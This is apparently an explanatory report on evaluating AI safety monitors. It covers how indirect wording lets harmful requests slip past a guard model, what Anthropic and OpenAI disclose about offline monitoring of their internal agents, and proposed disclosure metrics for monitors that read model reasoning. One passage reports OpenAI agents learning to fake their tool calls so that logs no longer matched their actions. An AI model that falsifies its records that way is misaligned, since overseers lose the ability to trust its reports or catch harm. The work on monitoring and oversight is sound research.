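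Karne's training experiment suggests that the softer wording left most of the evidence of harm in the text, so a monitor reading it could do much better if trained to use that evidence. After training on all three versions of 450 harmful requests and of 450 harmless ones, Qwen3Guard caught 89% of the answered indirect requests in a held-out set, up from 24%. It flagged only 1.1% of harmless requests with indirect wording. However, false alarms on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process, rose from 0.4% to 9.4%.

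Karne proposes that researchers report a monitor's recall on the requests the model would answer, alongside the usual metrics. This recall depends on both the monitor and the model, so a developer would have to measure it again whenever the model changes. It also excludes refused requests, though flagging those can still be useful if it leads a company to investigate someone who keeps trying. Some of the misses may be harmless, since two graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful for only 297 of the 344 requests. The main pattern also held for a second model, Qwen3 32B, but all the requests were single English messages from benchmarks rather than real traffic.

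### What companies report about monitors on their own agents

Anthropic and OpenAI also monitor the AI agents they use internally. This monitoring is mostly offline, meaning that a monitor reads transcripts after the agent has acted. People then review some of the transcripts it flags. The companies test these systems with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might cause.

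*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concludes that outsiders can't judge how well this monitoring works from what the two companies publish. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer, and later filters can discard a flagged transcript. For example, if monitors flagged 90% of attacks, filters kept half of those, and reviewers recognised 80% of the attacks they saw, the whole system would catch 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36%.

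According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50 of them, often after AI agents have made a first pass. If the company chose those 50 at random, a flagged attack would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. The actual selection process presumably does much better. A fair test would compare it with a simple rule that also picks 50 of the same 100,000 transcripts.

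OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as some they hadn't, according to IT Brief Australia. The employees are the baseline, and the monitor could at best tie with them on the reported interactions, where their recall is 100% by definition. The monitor's perfect score would be a good estimate of its recall on all incidents if the reported ones were a random sample, but GovAI points out that employees may notice only obvious cases.

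Over five months and tens of millions of coding sessions, the monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many caused by OpenAI's own tests. No real session triggered the highest-level alert, which could mean either that none warranted it or that the monitor missed those that did.

The transcripts can also be wrong. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents learned to fake their tool calls, so the recorded commands no longer matched what the agents had done. A better monitor reading the same transcripts would get the same false information. Detecting the mismatch would require a log that the agents couldn't alter.

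GovAI recommends that companies publish:

- the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also recommends that they make synthetic attacks resemble real ones, since the second and third figures would otherwise mean little. These figures would show how well the system works but not whether a simpler monitor would do as well, because none of the recommendations includes reporting a baseline's score on the same attacks.

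### Disclosing what access to reasoning adds

Davies and Bearman recommend disclosing five indicators, chosen from 21 candidates, for monitors that read a model's reasoning: outside access to the raw reasoning and details of the model's architecture, how readable the reasoning is, whether it reflects the model's actual computation, how much harmful behaviour evades the monitor, and how much the monitor improves when it reads the reasoning as well as the actions (uplift). In their November 2026 audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, they rated all three companies as fully disclosing uplift, though not in comparable forms, and only partly disclosing the other four indicators.

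Davies and Bearman avoid prescribing a particular test, partly so that developers can't optimise for it. They ask for results on each threat scenario as well as an overall score, and for one scenario to include biased reasoning that might mislead the monitor. For the indicator on evasion, they also ask developers to describe any important differences between the tested and deployed monitors. This would help show whether the tested monitor had information that the deployed one lacks.

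Developers should publish both scores along with the uplift figure, because uplift can fall for two reasons. Suppose a monitor scores 80% when it sees only actions and 90% when it sees everything, an uplift of 10 points. If the reasoning becomes less informative, the second score might fall to 83%. If the monitor gets better at judging actions, the first might rise to 87%. Uplift drops to 3 points in both cases, but the monitor performs worse only in the first.

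Uplift measures an information gap, because the monitor stays the same while its inputs change. It can justify keeping a model's reasoning readable, but it isn't evidence that the monitor uses the reasoning better than a simpler method would. In the example, a keyword rule that reads the same record might also score 90%. None of the five indicators covers this method gap. Developers could measure it by running a rule and a small trained classifier on the inputs they already give their monitors. Outsiders could do the same if they had access to the raw reasoning.
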